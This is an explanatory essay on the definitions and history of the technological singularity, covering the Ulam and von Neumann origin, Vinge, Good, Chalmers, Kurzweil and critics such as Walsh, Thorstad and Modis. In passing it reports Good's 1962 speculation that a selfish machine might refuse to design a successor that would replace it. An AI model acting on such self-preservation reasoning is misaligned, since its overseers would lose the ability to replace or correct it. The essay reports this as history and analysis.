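# What "the technological singularity" means: AI-based, post-human and general definitions

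## Where does the word "singularity" come from?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history, when technology ends life as people now know it. Writers use the term for at least three claims. In the AI-based singularity, machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving. In the post-human singularity, people enhance themselves, merge with machines or copy their minds into them, until they are no longer human in the present sense. In the general sense, a singularity is any irreversible transformation of human life by technology, whether or not anything more intelligent than a human ever exists.

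A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, not only in narrow ones such as chess or arithmetic. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion". Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence instead, with drugs, genes, implants or computer interfaces. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used this term broadly. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

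A posthuman is a descendant of humans whose abilities lie far outside the present human range. The word can mislead, because Vinge's "Post-Human era" is the time after humans stop being the most intelligent beings, and the beings who take over need not be descended from humans.

### The mathematical and the physical meaning

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value, grows without limit, or otherwise stops behaving as it does nearby. The usual example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and it keeps growing as x shrinks towards zero. At x = 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

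A function can have a singularity without becoming infinite. The absolute value of x, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 unchanged, is simply zero at x = 0. But its graph is a V, and the slope jumps from −1 to +1 at the tip. Mathematicians count the tip as a singularity too, because the function is smooth everywhere else but not there.

A more erratic kind is called an "essential singularity", a phrase that matters for the history below. An example is e (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/x, near x = 0. At x = 0.1 the result is about 22,000, but at x = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. x may also be a complex number, which can include a multiple of the square root of −1. In that case, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often in any region around zero, however small, so knowing only that x is very close to zero reveals almost nothing about the result.

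The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a singularity in physics as a breakdown in spacetime, though physicists and philosophers have had trouble making the idea more precise. The famous example is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density. According to NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy*, astronomers do not know whether this point is a physical structure or a purely mathematical one. The prediction may only mean that general relativity does not hold there, and that a fuller theory of gravity that includes quantum effects would give a different answer.

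The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole's centre. An object inside it would have to travel faster than light to get out, so no information about what happens there can reach an observer outside. The singularity is further in, where general relativity breaks down.

Writers on technology have borrowed the word from both mathematics and the physics of black holes, often together. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues say they think writers chose the word more because of black holes than because of mathematics. In their comparison, quantities such as density stop being meaningful at the centre of a black hole, just as an IQ score might stop being meaningful as a measure of a superintelligent mind. A horizon surrounds the centre, and similarly, people living before the change could neither predict nor understand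 what happens after it.

The comparison with a black hole's horizon is weaker than it looks, because no future can be observed in advance. Nobody in 1958 could get news from 1990, and nobody calls that a singularity. People get by with extrapolation, which means assuming that the patterns they know will more or less hold. The comparison adds something only if it means that extrapolation itself will fail at some point, and that idea fits the centre of the black hole, where the rules break down, better than its edge.

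Vinge, who did more than anyone to spread the word, came to much the same view of it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) began with a mathematical analogy, in which a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He then gave a physical analogy, in which it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He added a third definition, followed by a smiley: "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism". The objection that nothing in the real world reaches infinity therefore doesn't apply to Vinge's version, though it may apply to others.

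### Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled one of von Neumann's conversations, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these make it look as if mankind were nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not develop the idea further in the obituary.

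This sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. It is a second-hand account that Ulam published after von Neumann's death. Ulam does not date the conversation, which could have taken place at any time in their friendship of some 25 years. He puts the sentence before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one. He also does not say which of them introduced the word "singularity". It could equally have been von Neumann or Ulam, either during the conversation or when Ulam wrote about it, since both men would have known the term from complex analysis.

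Later writers have been less careful to distinguish von Neumann's words from Ulam's paraphrase. Eden and colleagues trace the modern sense to von Neumann, who they say "is quoted as saying" words that Ulam wrote. In 1993, Vinge correctly called the passage a paraphrase, but a line later he wrote that von Neumann "even" used the term himself.

An archive in Princeton holds the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) and a typescript of the obituary. On 30 December 1957, Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study, that he was sending a first draft "written in haste" and still uncorrected. That draft already contains the singularity sentence, word for word. Oppenheimer replied ten days later that he would not change a word. Ulam did change many words, including some close by, but he left this sentence alone. The phrasing was therefore Ulam's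 settled choice and not an editor's, and he had written it within eleven months of von Neumann's death. The draft adds no evidence that von Neumann used these words himself.

Ulam says that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by what the draft calls "analytic prolongation" and the printed version "analytic continuation". In mathematics, this technique extends a function beyond the region where it is known, and a singularity is a point to which it cannot extend. If Ulam meant the two images to go together, the singularity is the point where von Neumann's own way of forecasting would fail. Ulam never draws the connection, and he may simply have liked both phrases. He judges von Neumann's forecasts amazingly good on the politics that led to the Second World War, but wrong about the new calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war.

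The omissions in Ulam's sentence matter more for the later dispute over definitions. It mentions technology and "the mode of human life", but not intelligent machines or people turning into something else. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that humanity's interests might change and its present curiosity about scientific questions might cease. Von Neumann may well have had machines in mind, since he spent his last years on computing, the nervous system and a theory of automata (self-operating machines), work that Ulam describes a few pages later. But anyone who attributes the AI-based meaning of "singularity" to him has to assume that he did.

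The oldest surviving use of the word, von Neumann's, fits the general sense best. Vinge, who made the word popular, wrote in 1993 that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, so he thought the general sense missed it.

### From a comparison to a name

The ideas are older than the word, and Eden and colleagues list several early versions. Around 1870 the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines would soon evolve into artificial life far superior to human beings. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams measured technological progress by the amount of coal that society burned and found that it was accelerating. He later calculated that the process would culminate in about 2025. In a 1955 book, the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin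 looked forward to the biological enhancement of humanity and to a "critical point" in its evolution. Butler wrote about machines, Adams about technology in general and Teilhard chiefly about the human species, so the split between the three meanings existed before there was a common term for them.

The best record of the word is the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which collects dated quotations. The earliest is from a short piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. (Impenetrability is a property of a black hole's horizon, so the comparison confused the horizon with the centre.) His complaint was partly professional, because a novelist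 who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge later remembered first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's editors are still asking for a printed example from before 1983. Volunteers sent in most of their quotations, so 1983 is the earliest date anyone has found and filed. Ulam's sentence has no dated entry of its own. It appears only within a quotation from a 2001 interview, in which Vinge mentions the obituary and says again that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing".

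The word was first used as a comparison and later as a name. Ulam wrote "some essential singularity" and Vinge, in 1983, "a kind of singularity", both indefinite and with a small "s". By April 1989 a character in a story by Marc Stiegler, in the magazine *Analog*, asks whether someone has ever heard of "Singularity", with a capital and no article. In 1993 Vinge announced that he would write "the Singularity" for the purposes of his paper. A name suggests that there is one definite thing, where a comparison would prompt readers to ask how far the likeness goes. People can then argue about the date of that thing without having agreed on what it is.

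Writers who used the word did not agree on its meaning. Stiegler's character explains that Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". The character credits this idea to Vinge, but it is closer to Ulam's, since it concerns the pace of change and doesn't require a mind greater than a human one. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), the danger is artificial intelligence that can improve itself, and a speaker promises that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. Damien Broderick, in *The Spike* (1997), expected an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, or perhaps 2030. The word was already familiar enough to joke about in 1994, when the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the Singularity and dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete.

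The wider public met the word mainly through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* prompted dozens of responses, according to Eden and colleagues. The dictionary's latest quotation, from *The New yorker* in April 2011, sets a lower threshold than Vinge's in 1983, which was an intelligence greater than the human. Soon after a computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the magazine's writer described Kurzweil's Singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as human intelligence, "if not stronger", so matching human intelligence would be enough.

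The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction combines all three senses of the word in a single definition. It begins with the general sense, "the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society", then narrows to the AI-based one, the point at which artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) "outpaces human intelligence". After a semicolon, it adds the post-human sense, "the transition to posthumanity". The definition records usage accurately, but it leaves open which sense a particular writer means.

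Two people can argue about whether the singularity has happened without disagreeing about any facts, because they mean different things by the word. Suppose Ruth says it has already happened, since her children have never been lost in a strange city, they met half their friends online, and nobody could restore the world of 1990. Her sister Miriam says that is absurd, because no machine can do everything she can do, let alone do it all better. Ruth means an irreversible change in how people live, while Miriam means the arrival of a superintelligence, so neither sister's evidence counts against the other's claim.

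## What is the AI-based singularity?

The AI-based singularity would begin when people build a machine that is better than they are at building machines. The argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and later writers have tried to fix it or criticized it.

### Good's argument

In the passage that Vinge and many others quote, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

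He wrote that the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this condition.

Good had already described an "explosion" several years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). It would start once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The machine would only have to be good at design, not better than people at everything. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, since the better one would replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. So by 1962 he had considered both kinds of recursive self-improvement, in which a machine either builds a successor or rebuilds itself.

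The 1965 argument leaves unclear what "better" is being compared with. A machine might outdo every human designer and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010), arguing that a machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

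This gives a series in which each machine is more intelligent than its maker, but it doesn't specify by how much. A series can rise for ever without passing a fixed limit. For example, 1, 1.1, 1.11, 1.111 and so on never reaches 1.12. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that requires a further assumption about the size of the gains, and most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

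### Vinge's dates and his four routes

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge explained the reasoning behind his 1983 prediction. He argued that once a machine equalled human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable to them.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been promising things "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates to make his forecast easier to check. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

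He expected a fast change because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. People can test one in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such tests at far higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals.

The essay is the usual citation for the AI-based singularity, but Vinge lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and only one of them is an ordinary AI project:

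- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between computers and people may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge's essay includes routes to both the AI-based and the post-human singularity. Better interfaces and better biology would produce enhanced people, which is the post-human meaning. A network that becomes superhumanly intelligent together with its users is hard to classify as either. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, because the human brain has already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might reach superhuman intelligence first.

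Besides superhuman intellect, Vinge describes an "intellectual runaway", in which more intelligent beings keep producing even more intelligent ones, as the "essence" of the Singularity. Superhuman intellect could arise without a runaway. People might build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves and then find that neither they nor the machine could get much further.

Vinge described one way the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of the day might have ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less computing power than a brain. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever become superhumanly intelligent.

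### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. By AI++ he means, roughly, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

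1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. Good's selfish machine would be another example. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

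His timetable is slow for this subject. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers offers two arguments that there will be AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside and defines intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

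The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation might not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and he expects the same of a learning algorithm.

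For the step from AI+ to AI++, he combines Good's reasoning with what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption about the size of the gains that Good left out. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the designer is 10% more intelligent, its best design will be about 10% better too.

Chalmers's account, like Vinge's, includes enhanced humans. He stipulates that a brain with computer implants counts as artificial, so a person with good enough implants would be an AI+. Although his argument allows for this kind of enhancement, he suspects it would be only the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core limits speed and perhaps design.

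Other definitions of the AI-based singularity have slightly different requirements. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. This requires more than surpassing the most intelligent individual. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence that happens because each generation of systems creates the next. Under this definition, human engineers who built a superintelligence in a single step would not have caused a singularity.

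### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Chalmers distinguishes two processes that people often treat as one: an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, and a speed explosion, in which each generation is only faster.

The argument for a speed explosion starts from the observation that computers have doubled in speed at regular intervals. Suppose a doubling takes two years of design work, and machines with human-level intelligence take over the work. After two years they have doubled their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time stays under four years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, as Chalmers says, but perhaps not until the machines were very fast.

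Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman", and contrasted it with a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog time. The computer scientist Toby Walsh also uses a dog to argue against the singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) says that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess.

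The fast-dog argument is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce intelligence. It is weaker against Chalmers, who stipulates that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence and argues separately for an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. It is weaker still if the fast mind is human, because a thousand good engineers who could each do a century's work in a year would change the world a great deal without being any cleverer than today's engineers.

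### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers himself gives the simplest case in which the proportionality thesis fails. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with a steady 10% gain per generation and an intermediate case, in which each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number. All three start from an intelligence of 100, assuming that intelligence can be meaningfully expressed as a number.

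| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 125 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 133 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 156 | 121 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 167 | 121 |

If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence eventually passes any given level. If the gain halves with each generation, every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, and nearly all of it occurs by the fifth generation. Even if each generation also took half as long as the one before, so that any number of them fit into a few years, the total gain would still be about 21%.

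Walsh similarly says that a system will never more than double its intelligence if each improvement is half the size of the one before. That is right if the first improvement adds half of the starting level. From a starting level of 100, the gains would be 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and their total approaches 100. The ceiling depends on the first gain, so a very large first gain could still produce something very intelligent.

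The intermediate case shows that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, though people often treat them as if they did. Intelligence keeps growing without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink. It isn't enough for a critic to show that they will shrink, or for a defender to show that they will continue.

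### Do good ideas run out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest case for shrinking gains. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claims about growth after that point.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Returns fell because earlier researchers had already made the easier discoveries. He adds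 that a machine would do no better, because the remaining problems are hard whoever works on them.

He may well be right about the pond, but falling productivity doesn't stop progress if the amount of research rises fast enough. In one of his own examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies kept putting in more people and money. That makes about 21 doublings, so each one took, on average, roughly 15% more research than the one before.

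Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and for human researchers it surely is, because their number is limited. But in an intelligence explosion, the machines being improved also do the research. Suppose that whenever they double in ability, they also do twice as much research in a year. If the first doubling takes a year and each one takes 15% more research than the last, the second takes about seven months and the third about four. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years. Returns diminish in both cases, but growth speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

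The 15% figure is for transistors, so it would be rash to use it to forecast intelligence. But it shows that "good ideas get harder to find" cannot settle the question without an estimate of how much harder they get. Thorstad partly concedes this, noting that even some models that support an explosion include falling research productivity.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that the rate at which machine intelligence improves equals the design effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort a given improvement takes. Thorstad objects to Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low, not to the formula itself. Bostrom suggests, for example, that after the first successful simulation of a human brain, programmers could quickly simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad finds this plausible but irrelevant, because the first improvements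 to any new technology come easily, and an intelligence explosion requires much later ones to come easily too.

He also argues that research has bottlenecks. If people can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, however quickly their designers think. This seems to me the right objection to pursue, because it casts doubt on the assumption in the example above that twice the ability means twice the research. A defender can answer that clever researchers would look for ways around the slow tenth, such as methods that need fewer new chips or experiments. The outcome again depends on a quantity, in this case how much of the slow tenth, if any, they could avoid.

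### Does intelligence keep pace with computing power?

Even if computing power grows enormously, intelligence may not grow with it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, researchers applied exponentially more computing power and got only linear improvement in the results. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He argues that if intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people believe.

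This evidence is hard to interpret because the rate of progress depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one. If a player starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points, then 400 more, the odds of beating that opponent rise to about ten to one, then a hundred to one. The same progress is linear in points but exponential in odds. Chalmers recognizes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He answers that only measures that fit people's ordinary idea of intelligence should count. That is reasonable, but the ordinary idea was never meant for judging whether one mind is twice or ten times as intelligent as another.

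One way to avoid measuring intelligence is to look at what machines can do. Chalmers shows that his argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs some ability, such as programming, that lets whoever has more of it build systems with even more. The explosion then extends to other abilities only to the extent that they increase with programming ability. Chalmers thinks scientific ability might, but he is more doubtful about wisdom and happiness.

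### Is an intelligent machine a good designer of machines?

Walsh thinks that believers in the singularity overlook the difference between doing a task well and getting better at doing tasks, and he counts this among his strongest arguments. A program can beat every human at chess and still be useless at writing chess programs. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but better speech recognition did not improve deep learning. People had to do that themselves, with difficulty. Humans, too, find it far easier to get better at a particular job than to get better at learning.

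This objection fails against Good's 1965 version. His ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing AI, so a machine that could not do so would not be ultraintelligent. The objection then becomes a doubt about whether anyone will build such a machine. It is stronger against Chalmers, because he needs design ability to rise with intelligence, and his evidence for this is weak. He points to Alan Turing, who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance, though their abilities differed by a relatively small amount.

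Thorstad raises three objections to this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that the gains would last through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. And it is far from clear that Turing's machines could design anything, which the next step of an explosion would require.

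Walsh's description of AI is more dated than his distinction between doing a task and improving the ability to do it. Since 2016, AI systems have learned to write and test programs, which is much of the work of AI research. Their skill at programming can therefore help improve AI in a way that skill at speech recognition could not. Even so, machines may come to do the routine part of the research very well and still depend on people for the ideas.

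Walsh also asks why the runaway should begin at human intelligence, which is one stretch of a spectrum that starts with cockroaches. People may not be intelligent enough to build the machine that sets off the process. Chalmers would accept part of this. He says the process could in principle begin well below the human level, if a system were good enough at improving itself. He also admits that human-level intelligence might be the most that people can create, though he sees little reason to expect that limit.

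### How large does the explosion have to be?

Thorstad, Walsh and Chalmers all accept that growth has physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly produces heat that the chip cannot get rid of. Walsh adds that no computer can solve some problems in general, and that the difficulty of others grows faster than computers improve. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless growth, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the limit. Walsh replies that nobody has shown the limit to be far above human intelligence. How far above it the limit lies is what matters for this question, and neither of them can measure that.

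Some of the disagreement is about how much growth people predict, and how soon. Thorstad disputes the claim that sustained, accelerating growth will quickly carry machines orders of magnitude past the human level. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is much slower than Bostrom's model, which reaches a thousandfold increase within eighteen months, but it is consistent with Chalmers's view, which allows decades.

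More recent work often predicts something that sounds less exotic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very rapid AI progress, argues that AI that speeds up research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, research as a whole has to go 25 times faster than usual. That doesn't require unlimited growth, or a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's, so a ceiling on intelligence would be an objection only if it were quite low. Bottlenecks would still be an objection. By Thorstad's arithmetic, a 25-fold increase is impossible if more than 4% of the work can't be sped up.

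Walsh rejects the intelligence explosion but still expects machines to surpass human intelligence. In 2016 he thought this was 30 or 40 years away, and that we might have to program much of that intelligence "painfully ourselves". If so, it would not be a singularity by Chalmers's definition, because the machines would not have created one another. It might be one by Vinge's definition, depending on which of his two essences is used.

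## What is the post-human singularity?

The best-known version of the post-human singularity is Ray Kurzweil's, yet his definition does not mention posthumans. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Taken alone, this sentence defines the general sense, because it does not require implants, copied minds or even intelligent machines. Ruth, who thinks the singularity has already happened, could quote most of it to support her view when she argues with her sister.

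This definition makes the Singularity a period, so it makes little sense to ask on which day it happens. But Kurzweil doesn't keep to this definition, since on the same page he calls the Singularity "a transforming event".

Two pages later, Kurzweil writes that the Singularity will complete the merger of people's biological thinking with their technology, after which there will be no distinction between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality. In a 2006 article for the magazine *The Futurist*, he put the merger directly after the definition. Kurzweil therefore defines the Singularity by its effect, irreversible change, and explains it by a mechanism, the merger. People who call his singularity post-human are naming it after the merger.

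Kurzweil traces the idea to von Neumann, quoting the sentence that Ulam published in 1958. He replaces the words "and changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis, which leaves only the progress of technology. He then takes "accelerating" to mean exponential, which Ulam did not write. Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every equal interval, as when a sum doubles every year. A dropped stone also accelerates, but its speed rises by the same amount each second, not by the same percentage.

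### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that evolution, including technological evolution, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for building the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In 2005 he thought that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, was doubling every decade, and that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. He also thought that the growth of information technology was itself speeding up, because a technology that gives better value attracts more investment.

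He fits this law into a history of the universe in six epochs. Atoms and molecules store information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third and human technology in the fourth. In the fifth, the Singularity begins as technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes the matter of the universe for computing. Kurzweil plots milestones in this history and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily, from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

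One objection is that people remember recent inventions better than old ones, so any list of milestones will make progress seem to speed up. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists, from sources as different as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that his own choice of events produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the list-makers share.

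Enough time has passed to check the ten-year doubling. Kurzweil calculated that the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and he expected the next twenty-five years to achieve a hundred. The first quarter of this century should therefore have produced roughly five times as much change as the whole of the last one, which began without aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons or computers. The years since 2000 have brought smartphones, cheap genome sequencing and capable AI, but it's hard to argue that they have brought five times as much change as the twentieth century. A defender could say that historians need longer to recognize a milestone, though that would also make the law harder to test.

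Computing supports the law better. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. The increase is enormous, but doubling every year, the round figure he gave in 2005, would have made it about 260,000-fold. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but he had predicted that the doublings would come faster, and they seem to have slowed down.

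### Do growth curves level off?

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has the wrong curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter in the collection by Eden and colleagues, he argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass. The usual formula is:

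X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here X is the quantity at time t, M is its ceiling, t₀ is the time when X reaches half of M, and a sets how steeply X rises. The growth rate depends on both X and the remaining distance to the ceiling. While X is small, that distance is nearly constant, so the curve looks exponential. When X reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% too high, but at half the ceiling it is twice the true value.

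Kurzweil could therefore be looking at the early part of an S-curve without knowing it. But the same fact is also a problem for Modis, because early data give very little indication of where the ceiling is.

Modis tries to find the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the point where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards. Modis points out that a true exponential has no knee. If a quantity doubles every year, redrawing the graph to cover a range a thousand times larger moves the apparent bend by ten years. So he treats the knee as the time when growth begins to seriously affect society. American oil production looked exponential from 1859 to 1951. He puts its knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses used for personal transport, and finds that the ceiling was about fourteen times the level at that point. After also looking at world population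 and computer chips, he concludes that a trend at its knee can grow at most about fourteenfold.

He had data for most of the oil curve, but for chips he assumed the answer by requiring his S-curve to flatten by the late 2020s. He expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold from then-current levels. The newest chip in his data, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. The best chips of 2022, which Thorstad cites, had more than four times as many.

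According to Modis, Kurzweil answers that the growth will level off, but only after the Singularity. Until then, whenever one technology reaches its limit, another replaces it, so many short S-curves join into a long exponential. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, which also flattens. He uses the rate at which new products replace old ones to estimate how far along the larger curve is. Versions of Microsoft Windows lasted longest around Windows XP, and then new ones came faster again, so he expected their growth to end by the late 2020s.

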